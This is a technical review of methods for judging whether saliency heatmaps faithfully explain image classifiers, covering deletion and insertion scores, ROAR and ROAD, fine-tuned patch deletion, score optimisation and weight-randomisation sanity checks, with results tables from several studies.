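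Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts arise because the tests check different claims, not because of measurement error. An explanation that marks features as important could mean that the output depends on them, which deletion tests, or that they are enough to produce the output, which insertion tests. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation claims, and that this decision should follow from the explanation's purpose. For example, someone who wants to know whether a tumour detector would still work without the cross on its X-rays needs a test of dependence. This convincingly explains why deletion and insertion can disagree, but it is less helpful for choosing between black and grey as the replacement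 colour, since there is often no reason to prefer either.

Even exact Shapley values, which Zhang and colleagues used as their standard, can rank features in an order that doesn't get the best insertion score. Hama and colleagues describe a family of such cases. In one, three features raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 on their own, but the first two overlap and together raise it by only 3.5. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Inserting the third feature before the second gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a better score. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features, while the insertion score uses only one order.

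Deletion and insertion scores often also differ in their replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion. They worried that the network might mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon, and a blurred background avoids the sharp edges that could cause this. For deletion, however, blurring a small region hides too little, because a good classifier can fill in the details from the surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but if a heatmap does well on one score and badly on the other, either the direction of the test or the replacement values could be the reason.

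### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of replacement matters for a real network. The researchers computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Across their experiments they tried 11 replacements, including zero, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels from the same photograph and versions with scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that they consider the deletion score unreliable for comparing methods. They also note that a researcher could pick a replacement that favours a particular method.

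Two propositions in the paper explain the problem using weighted sums. If the replacement is zero, any map that ranks pixels by weight times value gets the best possible deletion score. For a weighted sum, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all do this. The other proposition covers adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The expected change in the output is then half the pixel's weight, whatever the pixel's value, so the best ranking depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues say that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best in this case. Strictly speaking, they have the order backwards, because this noise raises the output on average and the lowest score comes from starting with the smallest weights. But they are right on the main point, that changing how pixels are removed changes which information a map needs to get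 the best score.

The insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet-50, though less so on a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. Picard and colleagues tested 12 methods with 10 replacements and found that the rankings still depended on the replacement when they subtracted deletion from insertion, which some researchers had hoped would give a stable score.

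Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, got a more reassuring result. They trained a network called Ra-NEM to produce heatmaps that directly optimise the insertion and deletion scores. They then compared it with two other methods on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, using insertion minus deletion:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
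|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The scores change with the replacement, but the order of the methods stays the same. However, these are only three methods, and their scores are far apart. Ra-NEM's training also used the same three replacements as the test, which makes its lead less surprising. The result suggests that large differences between methods can remain when the replacement changes, but we can't assume the same for small ones, like the 0.015 gap in deletion score between RISE and Grad-CAM in the original ResNet-50 comparison.

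Ra-NEM is trained to get a good score, which makes the score weaker evidence that its maps are faithful. This training is desirable if the scores measure reliance, but if they partly measure how the network reacts to odd-looking images, the training may exploit those reactions too. Møller and colleagues checked that the maps change when they randomise the network's weights. This shows that the method does not ignore the network, but it does not rule out that the method exploits the test.

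Another approach is to average over several replacements, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, the mean colour and blur. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient replacement, but the result still depends on which replacements are included. In the three-feature example, the averages over both replacements are 10.375 for gradient times input and 11.125 for the gradient. Gradient times input does better only because its lead with zeros is larger than its deficit with (9, 0, 0).

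### Images unlike the training data

A more basic objection to both scores is the one Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues raised about altered images. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the network's output for it may be erratic. If the "dog" probability falls after a patch is blacked out, the network may have lost something it relied on, or it may be reacting to the black patch. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) made this objection to the deletion score and proposed weighting each output by a separate detector's estimate of how normal the altered image is.

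Picard and colleagues measured how much of each score comes from images unlike the training data. At each step of both tests, they calculated the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution by this measure, while the deletion score came mostly from images that were still in distribution. This makes sense because a deletion test starts from the real photograph and accumulates most of its score before the probability collapses, while an insertion test starts from an image with almost no content.

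They think this also explains why insertion rankings look so stable. Whatever the replacement, the highest-scoring methods would be those that get the network out of its unfamiliar starting state in the fewest steps. If so, the stability of the insertion score is no reason to trust it. Most of the score depends on how the network behaves on images far from those it was trained on. Its outputs on such images may still be meaningful, but we can infer little about them from its accuracy on normal photographs.

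A good replacement would remove the information in a region without pushing the image out of the network's training distribution. None of the replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. The more information a replacement removed, the further out of distribution it pushed the images. A network can also make a confident prediction from an image that looks empty to a person. When they gave the ResNet-50 images made up entirely of a replacement, it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

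An image generator could instead fill the gap with something realistic. Picard and colleagues object that this can restore the removed information. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow, and the test removes it. The rest of the image still shows a dog in a winter landscape, so the generator paints in more snow. The probability then hardly changes, and the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

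Their solution is to make a replacement image for each network. They adjust an image until the values entering the network's last layer are all zero, so that layer receives no evidence for any class. This balanced removing information and staying in distribution better than existing replacements did. Other researchers keep the replacement unchanged and retrain or fine-tune the network on altered images.

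### Black patches in breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how a poor replacement can hide the differences between heatmaps. It tests heatmaps for a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The model is a transformer, not a convolutional network, and its accuracy on the 116 test scans was only 0.57. A heatmap can be faithful to an inaccurate model, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, but the results may not carry over to more accurate models.

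They removed patches of each scan in four ways. The first two replaced the patch with "black" or "white", values far outside the range of the actual scans. The third used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculations, so nothing has to replace it. Convolutional networks can't leave out a patch as easily, because their filters slide over every position in the image. The table gives the deletion scores for five of the rankings they tested, where lower is better.

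| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as a random ranking at 0.355, so this test alone would make the heatmaps look worthless. With attention masking, the two best methods scored 0.336, compared with 0.512 for the random ranking.

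Most of this difference comes from the random ranking. Grad-CAM's score stays between 0.323 and 0.347 whatever the replacement, while the random score ranges from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are, so the order in which they are added hardly matters. Poolpol and colleagues blame out-of-distribution artefacts and extend this criticism to fixed replacement values in general. Their own figures support it only for black, because replacing patches with white or the scan's lowest intensity also separates the best methods clearly from random.

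They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout do alternate in first place, but the gaps are at most 0.01, well within the margins of error, and these two methods lead in all four columns. The study is therefore better evidence that a replacement can make a test useless than that it can make a good method score badly.

### Scores for a single image

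All these results are averages over many images, but a doctor looking at a heatmap wants to know whether that particular map is faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) investigated early on whether removal tests can be used to determine this. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and computed maps for 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. They also included a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Their main score, closely related to the deletion score, was the average drop in probability as they replaced up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

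For each image, they ranked the methods by score and then measured how well these rankings agreed across images, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, and it was that high partly because the edge detector consistently ranked near the bottom. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37. When they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the same test gave 0.13.

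Low agreement does not necessarily mean the score is flawed, since one method might really be better for frogs and another for trucks. But Tomsett and colleagues also compared the scores of the same maps on the same images under the two replacements, and the rank correlations were between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the method. So changing the replacement alone changes which images seem to have good maps. The study covers one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Still, a good average score for a method is weak evidence about any single map.

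Tomsett and colleagues also removed the least relevant pixels first, in which case a faithful map should keep the probability high for as long as possible. This reversed the ranking of the methods. Gradient times input, which had come first with the average colour as the replacement, fell to last. The edge detector, which makes its map without any access to the network, was among the best, ahead of real attribution methods. An edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of uniform colour, such as a clear sky, so painting over them with the average colour removes little that a classifier could use.

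## Can the removal tests be repaired?

Training a network on altered images before the test is the most direct way to stop it from reacting to their strange look.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). To score an attribution method, they computed its heatmap for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained a network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should fall sharply, so a low accuracy is a good score. They did this for 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks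 each time.

Retraining can recover most of the accuracy that a network loses when pixels are removed. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the information needed to classify the photographs.

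The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Averaging noisy maps with SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

However, ROAR tests a different network from the one that the heatmaps explain. For the tumour detector that relies on a small cross, a faithful heatmap highlights the cross, so ROAR deletes it from every X-ray. The retrained network learns to recognise tumours instead, its accuracy hardly falls, and the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is different. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. But a fall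 only shows that the pixels contained information about the label, which the original network may have ignored.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this point with images of two pixels. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. If a heatmap correctly shows that a model uses the second pixel, ROAR deletes that pixel, but the new network can still predict the label from the first, so accuracy stays perfect. A fixed "heatmap" that always ranks the first pixel top contains no information about the model, yet it gets a better score because deleting the first pixel brings accuracy down to chance.

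ROAR also favours heatmaps that highlight solid blocks of pixels over those that highlight scattered ones. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed half of each image in two ways, neither of which used the model. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% of the time when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered gaps leave enough neighbouring pixels to show what was there. This difference may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

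Blurring a heatmap makes its top-ranked pixels more compact, and Song and colleagues found that it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR result up to about the level of Grad-CAM's. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about it. Song and colleagues correctly conclude that a better ROAR score is not in itself evidence of a more informative map, but this doesn't show that the blurred maps are worse explanations. Blurring might put the same information into a more useful order, just as restoring a reversed ranking improves a map as an explanation without adding information. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias because they contain no information about the model in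 any order.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to test eight methods at five removal levels, with three repeats of each, so it left out ImageNet and used the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Hiding the gaps

The shape of the removed region can reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap highlights the object, and ROAR paints over it with a flat colour. A network retrained on the painted images can use the patch to tell which side the object was on, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good heatmap a bad score.

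To see how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained networks on the masks alone, which are black-and-white pictures that show which pixels a heatmap ranks highest, without any of the photograph. With masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, such a network classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their remedy is to fill the gaps so that a network can hardly tell where they are. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with twice as much weight on the four direct neighbours as on the four diagonal ones:

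x(i, j) = 1/6 × (sum of the direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the diagonal neighbours)

Some of the neighbours may also be missing, so a computer solves these equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to spot pixels that are exact averages.

This filling made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant. With a flat colour and retraining, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new filling, their correlation was 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference, as the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and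 debias". Scoring one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

Because ROAD doesn't retrain the network, it also tests the one that the heatmaps are supposed to explain, which removes the main objection to ROAR. Its results are consistent but can still be biased. Song and colleagues found that blurring heatmaps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, so the preference for compact regions remains. The way ROAD fills in removed pixels is a likely reason. In CIFAR-10, adjacent pixel values have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours of an isolated missing pixel nearly restores it. Removing a heatmap's top-ranked pixels therefore loses very little information if they are scattered, but if they form a solid block, the filling cannot restore the block's details. Image generators have a similar problem, since they can restore the snow behind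 the husky after it has been removed.

### One patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, remove much less of the image and prepare the network for exactly this kind of removal. Their in-domain single-deletion score divides each image into 16 square patches. First, they fine-tune the network, meaning that they continue its training for a while. In half of the training images, they replace one randomly chosen patch with a fixed value, roughly the average colour. Then they take a test image, delete each patch in turn and record how far the class score falls. Finally, they add up the heatmap's values within each patch and compare the two rankings of the 16 patches:

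score = average over images of r(heatmap total in patch m, fall in class score without patch m)

Here r is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose that deleting four patches lowers the class score by 5, 3, 1 and 0 respectively, while the heatmap gives them totals of 2, 9, 4 and 1. The heatmap ranks the most important patch third but still gets a correlation of 0.4.

This design avoids several problems of the earlier tests. The network is trained on images with one missing patch, so these images are no longer out of distribution. The position of the gap is random during training, so it gives no information about the class. One fine-tuned network works for all attribution methods, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each. The replacement value also has little effect on the ranking of methods. The ranking with the standard replacement had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random noise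 and 0.96 with the ranking for blur.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 attribution methods, including two that work only on transformers and two that belong to networks designed to be explainable. The table shows some of the scores, all for a ResNet-50 except those for the two specially designed networks.

| Heatmap | Score |
|---|---|
| BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable | 0.797 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, a network designed to be explainable | 0.314 |
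| Integrated Gradients, random-noise reference | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, same reference as the deleted patches | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 |

Even the best standard method did worse than the four-patch example's map, which misplaced the most important patch. The test is also fairly coarse, since each patch of a 224 by 224 photograph is 56 pixels wide. When Hesse and colleagues used 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, barely better than chance.

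BagNet's high score follows largely from its design. It judges small squares of the image separately, each at most 33 pixels wide, and adds up the evidence. Its heatmap shows the terms of this sum, and deleting a patch mostly deletes that patch's terms. So a heatmap can describe the effects of removal well when the network is simple enough. But that simplicity reduces accuracy. After fine-tuning, BagNet classified 68.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.9% for the ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues found the same trade-off more generally. Scores fell as they moved from an 18-layer ResNet to ones with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and the more accurate networks tended to have lower best scores.

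Fine-tuning the network changed which method did best. Without it, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and Integrated Gradients with a noise reference scored 0.261. With it, Integrated Gradients did slightly better than Grad-CAM. But most of the ranking stayed the same, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two versions.

Like ROAR, the test measures a changed network, although the change is much smaller. Fine-tuning shifted the probability of the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. But it changed the network's behaviour most on images with deleted patches, which are what the test uses. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the most damaging patch from each image, the original ResNet-50 was right 42% of the time and the fine-tuned one 54%. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuned network had become used to missing patches. It may also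 have learned to depend less on any single patch, in which case fine-tuning has altered the reliance that the test is meant to measure.

The score also covers only single deletions, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, so in the two-dog example it would treat both dogs as irrelevant.

These repairs lead to different conclusions. The table shows how three of the tests rank Integrated Gradients on its own, with SmoothGrad, and with SmoothGrad-Squared.

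| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | SmoothGrad-Squared | On its own | SmoothGrad |
| Retraining with ROAD's filling | SmoothGrad | On its own | SmoothGrad-Squared |
| In-domain single deletion | On its own | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad |

Each test has a different winner. Some of the disagreement may come from the smaller images and smaller network that Rong and colleagues used, and some from the leak through the mask, because SmoothGrad's masks revealed the class most clearly and ROAR penalises that. Still, someone deciding whether to smooth an Integrated Gradients map would reach a different conclusion from each test.

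### Optimising the score

Møller and colleagues argue for explicitly searching for the heatmap that scores best on removal tests. They reason that anyone who accepts insertion and deletion scores as measures of faithfulness should want maps that do well on them, and that most attribution methods optimize for these scores only indirectly.

They also prove that if the best set of n + 1 pixels always contains the best set of n, then the top n pixels in the ranking with the best insertion score are the best possible set of that size, for every n. Møller and colleagues concede that many real networks violate this condition, but they reply that any method that draws a single map already assumes something like it, because otherwise it would have to show a different map for each number of pixels.

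Møller and colleagues train Ra-NEM by keeping a random number of the pixels it ranks highest, replacing the rest, and adjusting Ra-NEM so that the class probability stays high. Once trained, it takes 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 for RISE. Its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE. On VGG-16, however, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. They suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map from what it learned in training instead of testing each new image, and so sometimes highlights the wrong area.

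In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised the insertion score separately for each image to find out what the score rewards. Their method uses five nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. It adjusts the masks step by step to raise the class score, then averages them into a heatmap.

The resulting maps had by far the highest insertion scores, 0.729 on VGG-16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.453 and 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But the maps consisted of scattered specks. In a sample of 100 maps, the largest connected piece contained on average only 2.4% of the highlighted pixels. The method's deletion scores on ImageNet were also the worst in the comparison.

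Specks could still be faithful if the network really relied on them. Zhang and McMillan therefore looked inside the network, at the feature maps of its last convolutional block, which they call channels. For each original photograph, they switched off the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, then the next most damaging one, and so on until the probability had fallen to half. This gave them a set of channels that support the original prediction. They then ran the insertion test again with these channels switched off and calculated

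ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with all channels on

If a map's insertion score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, for example, ρ is 0.375. A low ratio means the score depends on the same channels as the original prediction. For established methods, ρ was between about 0.34 and 0.46. For the directly optimised maps, it was 0.793 on VGG-16 and 0.822 on ResNet-50, so they kept about four fifths of their score. Switching off an equal number of random channels on VGG-16 hardly affected any method's score, so the number of missing channels does not explain the drop for the established methods.

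Zhang and McMillan conclude that the network classifies the optimised images correctly by a different route, which they call pathway rerouting. A high ratio shows only that the original channels are not necessary. As with the two dogs, they may still be active even though other channels would be enough. But these images also produced internal activations much further from the original photograph's than images from other methods did.

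The problem is easier to see with an entirely black image. Zhang and McMillan applied their method to one and requested each ImageNet class in turn, except the one the network already predicted. VGG-16 then predicted the requested class 94.7% of the time. Neither the black image nor the plain replacement that the masks blend it with contains anything to highlight, so the pattern that the network recognised must have come from the mask itself.

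The proposed fix, ClipGrad, restricts the search for masks. At each step, it computes how a change to the masks would alter the activations inside the network. The strict version blocks the parts of the gradient that would push an activation further from its value for the original photograph. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive for the original. The table gives the results for VGG-16 on ImageNet.

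| Method | Insertion score | ρ | Requested class from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | not tested |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | not tested |
| Direct optimisation | 0.729 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| With ClipGrad, strict | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| With ClipGrad, looser | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
| With ClipGrad, one-sided | 0.557 | 0.424 | 95.2% |

The strict and looser versions keep part of the gain in insertion score without the other symptoms. ρ can miss the problem in the one-sided version, which blocks changes in only one direction. That version's ratio looks normal, but it can produce almost any class from a black image. On a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan switched off image patches instead of channels, the ratio did not separate direct optimisation from two established methods. Zhang and McMillan present ρ as a way to compare methods and set no threshold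 for calling a map faithful. A low ratio also does not prove that a map is good, since Integrated Gradients had a ratio of 0.357 on VGG-16 with an insertion score of only 0.098.

These experiments weaken the case for optimising the scores, because a map can get the best possible insertion score while revealing little about the original prediction. Ra-NEM may be less vulnerable, since it produces each map in a single pass and can't search for tricks that work on a single image. However, Møller and colleagues checked the maps and the network's outputs, not its intermediate channels. Zhang and McMillan also note that they tested only blur and plain colours, and that more realistic replacements, such as ROAD's, might limit rerouting.

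### What earned the better score?

Researchers can misidentify why a method scores better, even when it was not directly optimised for the score. Several recent methods use image generators to improve Integrated Gradients, and their developers attribute the gains to the curved path that the generator plots from the reference to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger point out that these methods replace the reference as well as the straight path. Instead of a black image, they start from an image of noise, made by running the generator backwards from the photograph.

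To separate the two, Kavak and Wachinger removed the generators in three steps. First, they kept the noise image the generator produced but went from it to the photograph in a straight line. Next, they swapped these noise images between photographs, so that no photograph kept the one made for it. Finally, they used ordinary random noise, with no generator. They did this for two generators, PixelDiT and an older diffusion model, on three datasets and two classifiers. With up to nine measures, this made 48 comparisons per step for each generator. The table shows how often the simpler version was significantly better, significantly worse or not clearly different.

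| Simplification | PixelDiT: better / unclear / worse | Diffusion: better / unclear / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line instead of the curve | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Swapped noise images instead of matching ones | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Random noise and a straight line instead of the full method | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

The curve helped on some measures with PixelDiT but mostly hurt with the diffusion model. Matching each photograph with its own noise image did not consistently help, and breaking the match improved the deletion score in all 12 settings. Most of the gain therefore comes from replacing the black reference. On average, the deletion score was 0.264 with a black reference, 0.136 with the full PixelDiT method and 0.127 with a single random noise image. Averaging over 16 noise images lowered it to 0.090.

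Kavak and Wachinger also criticise DiffIG, a method that steers its paths with a model trained to predict insertion minus deletion, the same score used to test DiffIG. By their reading of DiffIG's published experiments, it keeps 96–99% of its best score without this steering. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over many paths.

Noise may have done better than black partly because Integrated Gradients scores higher on the deletion test when its reference resembles the replacement value. The random noise is centred on mid-grey, which is probably much closer than black to the average colour that Kavak and Wachinger used as the replacement. But this can't be the whole explanation, because noise also did better on measures that remove nothing, such as the pointing game, where the average score rose from 0.71 with a black reference to 0.81 with a single noise image. This effect also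 doesn't change the comparison between curved and straight paths, since both started from the same noise images.

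## Can a heatmap highlight regions the model does not use?

We can also test a heatmap by destroying what the network has learned, rather than altering the image as a removal test does, and seeing whether the heatmap changes. If it stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. In 2018, this test cast doubt on several popular attribution methods.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers. They computed new heatmaps, randomised the next block of layers down, and continued until, after 17 steps, no trained weights were left. Randomising one layer at a time while leaving the others intact gave similar results.

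In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained small networks on them. These networks could only memorise their training images. They gave the reassigned label for more than 95% of those images but did no better than chance on new ones. A heatmap that explains how a network connects images to labels should look different for these networks than for normally trained ones.

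| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map breaks up into separate pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Object still visible, but signs scrambled | Digit still visible, but signs change |

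Guided Grad-CAM maps also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. They concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests and the two guided methods fail. But Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut, because by one of their measures, structural similarity (SSIM), its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided methods' maps did.

The guided maps also closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. A person who sees the outline of a bird under the label "bird" may easily mistake it for an explanation.

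Adebayo and colleagues show how edges can appear without any learning. Their example is a network with one three-by-three filter, a ReLU and a final sum. Nine positions of the filter cover any given pixel, and each position affects the output only if its ReLU is on. The gradient for the pixel is therefore

∂S/∂x = Σ aₚwₚ, summed over the nine positions p

where wₚ is the filter weight that falls on the pixel and aₚ is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. In an area of uniform brightness, the nine ReLUs are either all on or all off, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs. The outline of an object can therefore show up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

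Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients keep the picture visible for another reason. They multiply by pixel values, so the black background of a handwritten digit always scores 0 and the shape of the digit remains. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of the randomisation on, and their SSIM with the original maps was almost half as high. So the method does respond to the weights, but the multiplication can hide this from a viewer.

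A small change can also make a failing method pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient times input by using the gradients of all class scores instead of only the chosen one.

### The dispute over the test

A heatmap can also stay the same for a legitimate reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network has to use the digit's strokes, and a random network will respond to them too, so faithful maps for both would highlight the digit. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

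They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph came from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso, and they trained a network to name its class. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, they added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

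These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, although they consist of example maps rather than measurements. On an ordinary photograph, a guided backpropagation map can still look much the same for a trained network and a random one, so a user can't tell from it whether the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomisation and removal tests contradict each other. For the removal test, they replaced the regions that each heatmap ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although it does worse than all three when the weights are randomised. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also clearly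 beat these three methods on the removal test. LRP passes the class score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it.

One reason for the contradiction is that the usual similarity measures reward noise. SSIM compares small patches of two maps, and one factor in its formula is

(2c + C) / (v₁ + v₂ + C)

where c is the covariance of the two patches, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, this factor is about 0.5. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which the test counts as an excellent result. A method that drew random dots would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

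The other reason is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a region, no layer above can use it, whatever its weights. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of a VGG-16 and found that a lawn and the surface of a lake remained irrelevant in the LRP maps, while faces and the outline of a fish remained relevant.

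They also prove that strongly active units tend to keep their influence under random weights. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total. By their formula, the less active group has about a 3% chance of having a larger total.

In a ResNet, skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained clearly correlated. A faithful map should then also stay similar, but the randomisation test would give it a worse score for that. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

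Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test so that it could still produce a ranking. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that methods gain less from being noisy. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad then did worse, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. The other version randomises all layers at once and replaces the similarity measure with

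(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

where complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the heatmap's values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly across the histogram's bins. The reasoning is that a random network's outputs are less certain, so a faithful map should become more disordered. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original verdict.

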